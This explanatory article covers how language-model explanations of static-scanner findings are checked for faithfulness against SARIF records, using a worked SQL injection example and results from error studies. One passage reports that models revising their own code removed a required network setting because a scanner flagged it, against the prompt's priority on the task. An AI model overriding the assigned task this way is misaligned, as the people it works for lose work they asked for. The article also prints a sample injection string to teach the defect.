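# Faithfulness checks for language-model explanations of software defects

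## What does a language model add to a scanner's output?

A scanner is a program that checks other software for defects. Static scanners read the code without running it, while dynamic scanners run the program and observe how it responds. A scanner reports each possible defect, called a finding, with only a rule name, a file, a line number and a short message. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) identifies this poor communication as a major reason why static scanners remain underused. Developers tend to dismiss a warning when they cannot tell why the scanner raised it, whether it is real or how to fix it.

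Several tools pass each scanner finding to a language model, which writes a readable explanation. The explanation can contain invented or altered details, or omit important ones. A faithfulness check looks for these errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence given to the model. How much this comparison can establish depends on what the scanner recorded and how much of the explanation comes from other sources.

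### What a finding record holds

A static scanner checks code against rules. Some are simple naming conventions. For security rules, the scanner often tracks data. It marks the places where outside input enters the program (sources) and the operations where that input can do harm (sinks), then searches for a route between them, which it reports as a data-flow trace. GitHub, which develops the scanner CodeQL, distinguishes local analysis, which follows values within a single function, from global analysis, which follows them through the whole program and takes longer.

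A finding record is the structured data that a scanner gives for one finding. Many scanners can write these records in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), which the standards body OASIS approved in March 2020. The current text is OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023). A SARIF file uses JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. The following is an invented record for a small web shop written in Java.

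| Field (SARIF name) | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule (`ruleId`) | `java/sql-injection`, linked to CWE-89 |
| Severity (`level`) | error |
| Message (`message`) | Query built from a user-supplied value |
| Location (`locations`) | `OrderDao.java:47` |
| Trace (`codeFlows`), source | `OrderController.java:31`, `request.getParameter("id")` |
| Trace, call | `OrderController.java:34`, `findOrder(id)` |
| Trace, string concatenation | `OrderDao.java:45` |
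| Trace, sink | `OrderDao.java:47`, `executeQuery(sql)` |

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of numbered types of software weakness. Number 89 is SQL injection, where SQL is the language programs use to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89* entry describes a program that builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. In the example, the program reads `id` from a web request and passes it to `findOrder`. Line 45 of the second file joins the value to the text of a query, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '`, and adds a closing quotation mark. Line 47 sends the query to the database. If a visitor submits `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of an order number, the condition becomes true for every row and the query returns every order.

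OASIS defines the steps of a trace as a "possible execution path", so a trace does not show that anyone has carried out the attack. Not every record has a trace. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, CodeQL may include one for only one kind of rule. SARIF also allows a scanner to mark a result "review", which means that a person must decide whether there is a problem.

Some values in a scanner's output describe the rule rather than the individual finding. A SARIF result with no severity of its own takes a default, usually from the rule. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* describes two more such values, a numerical security score and a label for how often the rule's results are true. CodeQL's SQL injection rule, documented in GitHub's *Query built from user-controlled sources*, has a score of 8.8 out of 10 and is tagged CWE-89 and CWE-564. CWE-564 covers SQL injection through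 the Java library Hibernate. The rule has both tags whether or not the scanned program uses Hibernate, so an explanation that mentions Hibernate because of the tag may repeat the rule accurately but misdescribe the program.

The SARIF standard requires a scanner's message to explain, as far as the information is available, the condition that led to the report, the risks of not fixing the problem and the possible responses, including when to conclude that the result is a false positive. Actual messages are often much shorter. Brakeman, a scanner for Ruby on Rails web applications, long printed one warning per line of a table, and its message for a dangerous shell command is still "Possible command injection". The project acknowledges that this is too little for most people outside security.

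### From the record to the reader

Brakeman's remedy is an add-on, Brakeman-LLM, which is a simple example of the usual sequence of scan, record, prompt, explanation and reader. The language model plays no part in the scan. Once the scan finishes, the add-on converts each warning to JSON and puts it in a prompt, along with a background document on that type of warning if one exists. The default prompt in Brakeman's source code asks the model to explain the vulnerability and potential fixes in fewer than 400 words. The answer appears after the warning in a text report and as an extra field in a JSON report. By default, the add-on includes a disclaimer that the text may contain errors.

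The add-on includes none of the application's source files in the prompt, so the model receives only the code quoted in the warning. In Brakeman's published sample, the warning concerns a line that inserts the request parameter `dir` into the shell command `ls`, which lists a directory. The generated explanation calls the vulnerability critical, although the warning rates only the scanner's confidence ("High") and gives no severity. It also states that the input arrives without sanitisation or validation, which one line of code cannot establish because a check could appear earlier in the same file. It then lists three attack strings and four fixes. The recommended fix replaces the shell command with Ruby's `Dir.entries`, which removes the command injection but still lists whichever directory the visitor names.

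Other designs give the model more evidence. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina et al., 2025) describes SAFE, an explainer built for a programming environment. SAFE adds the source code of the affected method to the prompt, along with the trace if there is one.

### Text, record, code and behaviour

Three comparisons are easy to confuse here: text against record, text against code, and record against the real behaviour of the program.

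A reader can compare the explanation with the record without opening the program, which is enough to catch the error if the explanation places the query at `OrderDao.java:74`. Comparing the explanation with the code requires the source files. If the explanation describes a query on the `customers` table, the reader has to check line 45 to see that the program queries `orders`, because the record names no table.

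Comparing the record with the program's real behaviour tests the scanner, not the explanation. Suppose line 33 of `OrderController.java`, which the trace skips, rejects any `id` containing a non-digit character. Then no attack string can reach the database by this route, and the finding is a false positive, a report of a defect the program does not have. (OASIS defines the term more loosely, as a result the user decides is not a problem.) Semgrep, which makes another scanner, warns in its documentation that its analysis considers execution paths that may not be feasible, and that users should expect both false positives and missed defects.

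Because the check at line 33 already blocks the attack, an explanation that exactly repeats the scanner's record misleads the reader. An explanation that points out the check would be correct, even though it would contradict the scanner's verdict.

Published evaluations do not always separate faithfulness to the warning from faithfulness to the code. For SAFE, Johnson and colleagues asked four security trainers to rate "accuracy", defined as capturing both the original warning message and the meaning of the code. A poor rating could mean that the text departed from the warning or from the program.

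Precision is the share of a scanner's reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the scanner reports. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only if both are high.

The SAFE study also tested language models as detectors, without a scanner, on more than 2,000 Java test cases. GPT-5 reached a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.98, for an F1 of 0.87. The older GPT-4o had a recall of 1.00, but its precision was only 0.59 and its F1 0.74, because it also flagged many safe programs. The same measures can grade a check on explanations, where the items to find are unsupported statements. Each sound statement that the check rejects lowers the check's precision.

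### Grounded, faithful and correct

Many checks first divide an explanation into claims, single statements that a reader or a program can check separately. A claim is grounded if the supplied evidence supports it. "The value enters at `OrderController.java:31`" is grounded in the example record. An explanation is faithful if it neither adds to the supplied evidence nor contradicts it. A claim is correct if it is true of the actual program, whatever the scanner reported. If line 33 rejects everything but digits, the claim that unsafe input reaches the query is grounded but incorrect.

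An omission is a fact in the evidence that the reader needs but the explanation leaves out. If an explanation discusses only `OrderDao.java:47`, all its claims may be grounded, but the developer may still not learn that the value comes from a web request in a different file. Leaving out a field the reader does not need does not count as an omission. For example, Brakeman's prompt instructs the model to ignore the fingerprint, an identifier for the warning.

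Earlier research on automatic summaries distinguished whether a source supports a statement from whether the statement is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues defined intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source document, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. The wrong line number 74 would be intrinsic. A statement about the `orders` table, from a model that had seen only the record, would be extrinsic, though in this program it would happen to be true. In the summaries they studied, most hallucinated content was false as well as unsupported.

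"Faithful" has a different meaning in research on how models reach their outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg used it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, which they distinguished from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a model rates the example finding as serious and gives as its reason that request data reaches the query. That reason agrees with the trace, but the model might have given the same rating from the rule name alone, with the trace deleted from the prompt. The stated reason would then be unfaithful to the model's reasoning, and comparing it with the record would not reveal this.

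Researchers cannot observe a language model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies may capture different aspects of that reasoning. Johnson and colleagues (2026) conclude that an explanation deserves most trust when the reader can check it against something outside the model.

### Where the record runs out

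An explanation of the example finding might contain the following sentences.

| Sentence | Kind | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The `id` parameter read at `OrderController.java:31` reaches `executeQuery` at `OrderDao.java:47`. | Restated evidence | The record |
| Nothing on the way validates or escapes the value. | Inference about this program | The source files |
| A visitor could read other customers' orders. | Inference about this program | The source files and the database settings |
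| SQL injection can also let attackers change data. | General knowledge | The CWE-89 entry |
| Use a prepared statement. | General knowledge (repair advice) | The CWE-89 entry, and the code for whether the advice fits |

Under a strict test, the record supports only the sentence about `executeQuery`. A developer who already has the record gains little from that sentence beyond easier reading. The terse message lacked the consequences and the repair, which a message should include under the SARIF standard. A check that rejected every claim the record doesn't support would remove most of what the language model had added.

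Exempting general knowledge from checking is also unsafe. A prepared statement fixes the text of the query in advance and passes the value separately, so the database does not interpret the value as SQL. MITRE recommends the technique but warns against building query strings dynamically within it. If a developer keeps the concatenation at line 45 and passes the finished string to a prepared statement, the injection vulnerability remains. The advice is sound in general, but whether a particular edit follows it depends on the program's code.

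Whether a claim is grounded therefore depends on the evidence the tool supplies. The CWE-89 entry, if the prompt includes it, supports both the sentence about changing data and the general advice to use a prepared statement. Brakeman-LLM's background documents can also support such claims. The lines in the trace are not enough to support the claim that nothing validates the value, because they skip line 33, where there could be a check. Even the complete source code may not show whether a visitor could read other customers' orders, since that can depend on the database account's permissions.

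## What do the explanations get wrong, and how often?

Suppose a language model receives the finding record from the web shop, without any source files, and writes this explanation:

> This is an SQL injection vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.8. The application reads the request parameter `id` at `OrderController.java:34`, passes it through `sanitizeInput()` and runs the query at `OrderDao.java:47`. The attacker does not need to log in. The recommended fix is to use `PreparedStatement` instead.

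CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. `PreparedStatement` is Java's version of the prepared statement. The explanation contains eight claims.

| Claim | What the record holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is SQL injection | Rule `java/sql-injection`, CWE-89 | Supported |
| The query runs at `OrderDao.java:47` | Sink at line 47 | Supported |
| The value is the request parameter `id` | `request.getParameter("id")` | Supported |
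| The program reads it at `OrderController.java:34` | Source at line 31 | Distorted |
| The value passes through `sanitizeInput()` | No such step | Invented |
| The CVSS score is 9.8 | Level "error", no score | Invented |
| The attacker needs no login | Nothing about access | Unsupported inference |
| Use `PreparedStatement` | No repair advice | Sound general advice |

The wrong line number does little harm, because line 34, which calls `findOrder`, is in the trace and only three lines from the correct line. The invented function is more dangerous, because a developer who believes the program already sanitises `id` may dismiss a real vulnerability.

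The claim about logging in is based on a fact in the record, that the value arrives in a web request. But the record contains nothing about access, and many shops show orders only to customers who have logged in. The claim may be true of this shop, but checking it would require the source files or the server's configuration.

The explanation also leaves out line 45, where the program joins `id` to the text of the query. The recommended repair works only if the developer changes this line. The table has no row for this omission. Anyone who grades an explanation claim by claim has to look for missing facts separately.

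### Inflated severity and false alarms

When a language model invents a severity score, the score tends to be too high. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 vulnerability reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report flaws for a reward. They compared the models' CVSS scores with those agreed by the researcher and the software's vendor. Across 30 combinations of model and prompt, the models scored 45% to 91% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

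A fixed formula computes a CVSS score from eight properties of the vulnerability, such as whether the attack works over a network, what privileges the attacker needs and how badly it harms confidentiality. In the reports that Feng and colleagues examined closely, models sometimes assumed the worst case for a missing property. The 9.8 and the missing login in the web shop explanation may therefore both come from a single guess about the required privileges.

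The Huntr percentages do not apply directly to scanner findings. Rewards usually increase with severity, so researchers have a reason to stress a flaw's possible consequences, whereas a scanner often attaches the same neutral message to every finding from the same rule.

An explanation can also present a false positive as a real vulnerability. If line 33 of `OrderController.java` rejects every `id` that contains a non-digit character, the attack cannot work. *Through a Scanner Falsely* (Werrett, 2025) describes a comparable case at Semgrep. An AI code reviewer reported a critical flaw in login code that used the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site. According to its explanation, an attacker could redirect the login and take over accounts. The reviewer also supplied a command to demonstrate the attack. The code did have a weakness, but the company's servers reject requests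 with the wrong Host header, so the attack was impossible and the reported severity was wrong.

Johnson and colleagues noticed the same tendency in SAFE, whose explanations of false positives still implied that the code was vulnerable. SAFE's prompt asks the model to explain "the vulnerability detected", which implies that there is one. Models that write code also defer to scanners. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that in 79 of 83 cases, models revising their own programs removed a network setting that the task required, because a scanner had flagged it. They did this even though the prompt had told them to put the task first.

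### How often the explanations are wrong

Few studies have asked people to label explanations of scanner findings. One of them, the SAFE evaluation, covers only six findings, all from a public benchmark. Four security trainers rated every explanation "good" or better for faithfulness, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate. The larger studies cover related tasks, in which the model receives code or a bug but no scanner finding.

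Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested whether models that recognise vulnerable code also know what is wrong with it. They gave ten models the vulnerable and patched versions of code for 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, under two prompts. Each model had to decide whether the code was vulnerable and state the root cause. The language model GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a reference that human experts had verified. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) were based on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning.

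In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf`. The real defect was a call to `strncpy` that read past the end of a buffer, and its explanation described that call as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would probably repair the wrong line.

The 30.3% is not an error rate for vulnerability reports alone. Only 2,280 of the answers concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some on patched code. The judge also compared only root causes, so an answer with the right cause and several invented details would count as a match. On a sample that experts also labelled, the judge was wrong about 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

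Lu and colleagues also sorted the flawed answers into 12 types. Misread code and faulty logic were the most common in every model, and fabricated names and functions were rarer. One frequent error was to collect evidence for a vulnerability but ignore a check that rules it out. In the web shop, that would mean overlooking line 33. A search for invented names like `sanitizeInput()` would therefore miss most of the errors in their data.

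Models are better at describing symptoms than faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models review small programs, each in a correct and a buggy version. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its rationale described the correct symptom, such as wrong output, in 91–100% of cases, but named the correct type of fault in only 38–75%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

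Some of that gap comes from the labels. In the example Jin and Chen print, a loop that counts digits stops when `n` reaches 12 instead of 0. The rationale identifies this condition but describes it as missing logic, whereas the label is "wrong value". GPT-4o matched the rationale against the label, and the answer counted as a failure, though a developer could have used it to fix the bug.

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations of repairs from three systems that fix bugs automatically. Two human annotators compared each explanation with the developer's own fix, the bug report and the tests. They judged 1,217 explanations (69.3%) incorrect. The rate ranged from 57% for a system that used GPT-4o to 88% for one that used the older and smaller CodeLlama 13B. One incorrect explanation accompanied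 a patch that passed every available test. According to the explanation, the program should not have returned a certain piece of text. Returning it was correct, and the actual bug was that the program never checked whether the text existed.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inspected 812 repairs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 and found "repair hallucinations" in 590 (72.7%). They use the term for any patch that does not compile, fails the developers' tests or departs from the repair the developers intended, so the figure is closer to a failure rate for patches than to a count of invented statements. In 45.9% of the 590, the model had changed code that did not cause the bug.

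The study also examined what the models understood along the way, though not through prose explanations. Cai and colleagues asked for outputs that they could check by running the program:

- Which existing tests expose the bug? The models named exactly the right set for 23–41% of the bugs.
- Which lines do those tests execute? Of the 44 lowest-scoring predictions, 39 went wrong at a branch such as an `if` statement. An explanation of a data-flow trace depends on the same judgement about which path the program takes.
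- Can the model write a new test that exposes the bug? Between 31% and 48% of the new tests were valid.

Better answers tended to accompany successful repairs. But even for patches that passed the developers' tests, 46–68% of the new tests were invalid, depending on the model, so a working fix is weak evidence that the model understood the bug.

| Study | Input | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
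| Johnson and colleagues | Scanner findings and code | Ratings of whole explanations | None below "good" for faithfulness |
| Lu and colleagues | Code | Causes given for correct verdicts | 30.3% wrong |
| Jin and Chen | Task description and buggy code | Rationales for correct rejections | 25–62% miss the fault type |
| Nguyen Tung and colleagues | Buggy programs | Whole explanations of repairs | 69.3% incorrect |
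| Cai and colleagues | Buggy functions and tests | Patches | 72.7% faulty |
| Feng and colleagues | Vulnerability reports | Severity scores | 45–91% too high |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they depend on how each study counts errors. Four of the eight claims in the web shop explanation are distorted, invented or unsupported. Its error rate would be 50% in a study that counts claims, 100% in one that marks a whole text as wrong if any part is wrong, and 0% in one that checks only whether the explanation names the right weakness and the right sink.

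The studies also leave out different cases. Lu and colleagues' 30.3% excludes every answer with a wrong verdict, and Jin and Chen's percentages exclude the buggy programs that a model accepted. Errors may also vary within one kind of text. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found different patterns in different sections of bug reports. The percentages in the table are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. None of them is an estimate for explanations of scanner findings.

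### Where the errors come from

Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them, mostly on tasks other than explaining scanner findings.

The most obvious possible cause of these errors is missing context. The model that explained the web shop finding had no source files, so it couldn't see what happens to `id` between the lines in the trace. It could only give a complete account of the value's route by making up the missing steps. Cai and colleagues describe a similar invention in a model's repair. The developers' fix used a new variable, `removeGlobals`, which they had declared outside the functions shown to the model. The model wrote `removeGlobal`, which did not exist anywhere in the project. Cai and colleagues call missing context only a potential cause, because they inferred it from the errors afterwards.

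*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested whether extra context helps coding agents find defects. The experiment used 50 known memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. When the researchers supplied a list of the functions that reserve and release memory, Codex found 45 of the leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. The experiment did not test whether such information also reduces errors in explanations.

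A model may also fall back on textbook knowledge of the weakness. General accounts of SQL injection often mention unsanitised input, so `sanitizeInput()` is a plausible name for a step the model cannot see. The `sprintf` error fits the same pattern. Programming guides commonly warn against `sprintf` because it writes without a length limit, and `strncpy` looks safer because it has one.

Lu and colleagues tested how much models depend on such surface features. They took 100 small programs, renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that left the flaw and the program's behaviour intact. A model that followed the logic of the code should have given the same answers, but the average F1 for reasoning, which requires the right root cause for vulnerable code, fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. The result shows that the models relied on more than the program's logic,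 but it doesn't prove that they used textbook knowledge instead, because the extra code also gave them more to read.

The share of correct verdicts with a wrong cause also fell, from 34.6% to 26.1%, when the prompt named the weakness class (CWE type). Scanner records usually include this type, so explanations of scanner findings may already benefit.

A model can give a recalled score even when the properties it lists produce a different one. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 listed CVSS properties that give a score of 10.0 but answered 9.8, relying on a value it recalled from an "official calculator".

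Fixed templates may also lead models to make unsupported claims. SAFE's prompt requires the cause, consequences and mitigation of every finding, so the model has to write about consequences even if the evidence contains none. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding template for vulnerability reports, with fields for impact, possible entry points and three to five attack steps. One small model, Falcon-H1R-7B, followed the format consistently, but two LLM judges gave it only about 5.5 to 6.1 out of 10 for factual grounding. Jamwal and colleagues did not run the system without the template, so the low scores could reflect a weak model.

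Jin and Chen compared a prompt that asked only whether a program met its requirements with prompts that also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a fix. On one benchmark, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 36% to 74% with the explanation and to 88% with the fix. The effect varied between models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it had to give an explanation, then more when it also had to propose a fix. Across the five models, nearly half of the rationales for wrongly rejecting a program were claims of a logic error, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Asking for more output can lead some models to report faults that do not exist. A compulsory impact section might have the same effect, but Jin and Chen did not test one.

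Long inputs might explain some omissions. Length is unlikely to explain why line 45 was left out, because the web shop trace has only four steps, but other traces cross many functions and files. Jamwal and colleagues mention that models can overlook evidence in the middle of a long input, but they didn't test this in their system. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, the defects that the tools missed tended to involve larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both Codex and Claude Code failed to identify the project's own function for reserving memory. Large files also tend to be more complex, so length may not be the cause. If length does matter, adding source files to a prompt reduces how much the model has to guess but makes it more likely to overlook something.

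## How much can exact checks against the scanner's record catch?

The invented function (`sanitizeInput`) and the invented score (9.8) in the web shop explanation are easy to catch because neither appears in the finding record. A short program can search the record for both without a language model, and it gives the same answer every time. But it can check only details that it can look up, and many errors contain no such details.

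### Looking up names and numbers

The simplest exact check tests membership, meaning whether each detail in the explanation occurs somewhere in the record. It has three steps.

1. Extract the details. Search patterns pick out file names with line numbers, names in code formatting and decimal numbers. A word list covers the names of common weaknesses, such as SQL injection.
2. Normalise the details and the record, so that different spellings of the same thing match. The program removes the brackets from `sanitizeInput()`, rewrites "line 34 of OrderController.java" as `OrderController.java:34`, reduces the rule name `java/sql-injection` to "sql injection" and splits code such as `request.getParameter("id")` into its separate names.
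3. Look up each detail in the record and flag the claim if the detail is missing.

A stricter version also checks each location's role in the data-flow trace. If the explanation gives a line as where the program reads the parameter, the check compares that line with only the source step instead of the whole record. The table shows both versions on the eight claims from the web shop explanation.

| Claim | Real error? | Membership | Membership and roles |
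|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is SQL injection | No | Passes | Passes |
| The query runs at `OrderDao.java:47` | No | Passes | Passes |
| The value is the request parameter `id` | No | Passes | Passes |
| The program reads it at `OrderController.java:34` | Yes | Passes | Flagged |
| The value passes through `sanitizeInput()` | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| The CVSS score is 9.8 | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
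| The attacker needs no login | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Use `PreparedStatement` | No | Flagged | Flagged |

The membership check flags three claims, of which two are real errors, so its precision is 2/3. The other flag, on `PreparedStatement`, is wrong because the advice is sound. The check finds two of the four errors, so its recall is 2/4. It misses the wrong source line because `OrderController.java:34` appears elsewhere in the trace, and it misses the claim about logging in because that claim contains no name or number to look up.

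With roles, the check also catches the wrong source line, because the source step is at line 31. Precision and recall both rise to 3/4.

These scores depend heavily on the explanation's wording. If the model had recommended "a prepared statement" in ordinary words, the patterns would have extracted nothing from the advice, and the membership check would have wrongly rejected nothing. If it had written that the program "cleans the value first" instead of naming `sanitizeInput()`, the check would have missed the most dangerous error in the explanation, and recall would have dropped to 1/4.

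Adding evidence, such as the CWE entry that SAFE looks up for a finding, can avoid the wrong rejection. A check that splits `PreparedStatement` into words and ignores plurals would then find the advice in the CWE-89 entry and accept it. But each added document is also more text that a false claim could match. If a general guide to SQL injection contains the advice "sanitize input", the same check would accept `sanitizeInput()` even if the web shop's code contains no such function.

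Normalisation involves a similar trade-off. It stops the check from rejecting sound claims over a difference in brackets or date format, but too much of it makes different things identical. For instance, a check that ignores directories cannot tell apart two files called `OrderDao.java` in different parts of a project.

### Searching for omissions

The same comparison can also run from the record to the text, to find facts that the explanation leaves out. In the web shop, it would flag that the explanation omits line 45, but also that it omits `findOrder`, CWE-89 and the severity level "error", which this reader may not need. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which fields an explanation must contain.

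Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, tested checks for false and missing information in a system that drafts reports about damaged medical devices. The system uses search patterns to extract dates, numbers and identifiers from the input and the generated text. It stores each value in several formats, so that 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. The researchers replaced values in real reports with false ones and removed important information from others. The patterns found 83% of the false values and 90% of the missing ones. The system compares whole statements by similarity instead of exact matching, and it found 72% of the false statements and 65% of the missing ones.

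Values with a fixed format were therefore easier to check than free statements, but the patterns still missed about one false value in six. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well the patterns cover the field's formats. Scanner records should be comparatively easy to check because SARIF fixes their structure, but the model's explanation can still refer to a line or function in any form.

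### Checking what the model declares

To check roles, a program has to work out what a sentence states about each value. It might treat a location after "reads" as a source and one after "runs the query" as a sink, but this rule would fail on "the value comes in through line 34". A designer can avoid this problem by requiring the model to fill in a form alongside its text.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this approach on credit-card recommendations, not on software. A conventional optimisation program chooses the best one to three cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The program's output consists of evidence items, each with an identifier and a type. One type, for example, covers how a card's fee compares with what the card earns. For every claim, the model supplies the text, a claim type and lists of the evidence items, names and numbers that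 the claim uses. VerityGate then applies four tests, which it calls gates:

- Evidence: every listed identifier exists in the program's output.
- Names: every listed card, spending category or currency is on the list of allowed names.
- Numbers: every listed number matches an allowed number character for character. Whole numbers from 0 to 3 always pass.
- Claim type: the claim cites the type of evidence that its own type requires. A claim that a fee is worth paying, for example, must cite the item about that fee.

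The user sees only the claims that pass every gate. VerityGate can first send the model up to ten error messages and ask for a corrected list.

The experiment combined 50 spending profiles, three customer goals and three models. Each of the 450 combinations ran twice, once with the full evidence in the prompt and once with only a short summary, giving 900 explanations per repair setting. The results below are for the prompts with full evidence.

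| Model | Claims that pass, no repair | Claims that pass, one repair | Passing claims per explanation, no repair | Passing claims per explanation, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair clearly helped GPT-4o-mini and slightly helped Sonnet, but Llama's gain was small enough to be chance. Llama and Sonnet also produced fewer passing claims after repair than before. The figures imply that Sonnet went from about 13.7 claims per explanation to 12.3, losing roughly one passing claim for every two failing ones. Part of the improvement in its pass rate therefore came from making fewer claims.

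A model can have a higher pass rate when it has less evidence. Without repair, 26.1% of GPT-4o-mini's claims passed when it had only the summary, compared with 19.7% when it had all the evidence. With only the summary, it wrote shorter explanations that mentioned fewer names and numbers, so each claim had fewer details that could fail a check. But those explanations contained an average of only 1.29 passing claims, compared with 1.60 when it had all the evidence. An explanation of a scanner finding could likewise get a perfect pass rate by stating only that the weakness is SQL injection. Gupta therefore reports the number of passing claims together with the pass rate. Filtering can also remove every claim in an explanation. Even after repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left.

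### Why a rejected claim may not be a hallucination

Before repair, VerityGate rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. Gupta warns that these are not hallucination rates, since most of the rejected claims had cited the wrong type of evidence. After one repair, the claim-type gate accounted for 652 of GPT-4o-mini's 672 failing claims (97.0%), 753 of Llama's 763 (98.7%) and all 841 of Sonnet's. Across 150 explanations, the other three gates found only one error by Sonnet, which was in a number.

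In a smaller rerun that recorded every citation, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the claim-type check cited some evidence. Claims about fees, for instance, often cited an item about which card earns the most in a category. The original prompt gave the type of every evidence item but not the type each claim needed, which may have caused some of the failures. This omission cannot explain all of them, because the repair messages included the required types and hundreds of failures remained. A second repair by Sonnet produced no clear gain.

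Two small studies compared VerityGate's decisions with those of human raters. One covered the evidence, name and number gates. Three people with a computer science background marked whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence. The majority agreed with VerityGate on 12 of the 24 claims that gave a usable comparison, about what chance would produce. All three raters accepted four claims that VerityGate had rejected, mainly because of formats such as 2400.0 instead of 2400.00. They all rejected one claim that VerityGate had accepted. Its text mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, but the model had left its lists empty, so VerityGate had nothing to check.

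Gupta argues that this disagreement supports mechanical checking, since the raters also disagreed with each other while the program always gives the same answer. Consistency has some value, but a program can be consistently wrong, as when it treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. The claim-type gate did better, with a majority of raters agreeing with 22 of the 25 rejections they saw. The sample contained no accepted claims, so it could not reveal errors that the gate had missed.

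Asking a language model which explanation is better also cannot replace VerityGate's results. GPT-4o judged whether the surviving claims from the full-evidence prompt were more useful than the unfiltered text from the summary prompt. It judged 150 pairs, each in both orders. It picked the first explanation in 83% of the 300 calls and reversed its verdict in 66% of the pairs when the order changed. On average it preferred the unfiltered text. GPT-4o did not have the evidence, so its choices measure how useful the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were.

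### What the form leaves unchecked

VerityGate's most important limit is that it checks the lists the model declares, not the sentences the user reads. Suppose a similar tool for scanner findings received the claim "The value passes through `sanitizeInput()` before the query at `OrderDao.java:47`", but `sanitizeInput()` does not exist. If the model listed only the sink step, the file name and the number 47, every listed item would be in the record, so the false claim would pass and the developer would read it.

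The form would not catch the wrong source line either. A claim-type rule could require any claim about where the value enters to cite the source step of the trace. But VerityGate checks numbers against the full list of allowed numbers, not just those in the cited item, so a claim could cite the source step, give the line as 34 and pass both gates. To catch the error, the tool would have to compare the claim's line number with the one in the source step.

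Checks on citations have a similar gap. In *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, Arafat (2025) had language models answer questions about 30 Python projects and cite the file and line range behind each answer. A program tested whether each cited range overlapped with the code the model had received. It flagged 8% of responses for malformed citations, nonexistent files, or line numbers off by 10 to 50.

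The remaining 92% had valid citations, but in about a third of these the model had cited nothing in the required format, so the system had added the top search result as a citation. These added citations pass automatically. Even when the model supplies the citation, passing the check shows only that the cited lines were in the prompt, not that they support the answer. The false claim about `sanitizeInput()` could pass with a citation to lines 31 to 34 of `OrderController.java`.

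Exact checks are nonetheless fast enough to run on every explanation. VerityGate typically takes about 9 microseconds to check 14 claims, which is negligible next to the time needed to generate the text. Gupta did not compare it with a fixed template that a program fills in from the evidence. That comparison would be useful because a template could state the same names and numbers without any risk of inventing them.

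### Extracting claims from the prose

In some systems, a language model reads the finished explanation and converts its statements into fields, which an ordinary program compares with the evidence. This removes the gap between the declared lists and the prose, but the conversion can introduce errors.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) applies the method to explanations of predictions, such as whether a student will pass an exam. The evidence is a table from SHAP, a technique that calculates how much each input to a predictive model raised or lowered the prediction. One language model turns the table into a short narrative about the four most important inputs. An evaluator model then extracts each input's rank in importance, sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value from the narrative. Fixed rules compare these with the table and report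 any mismatch, and the writing model revises the text.

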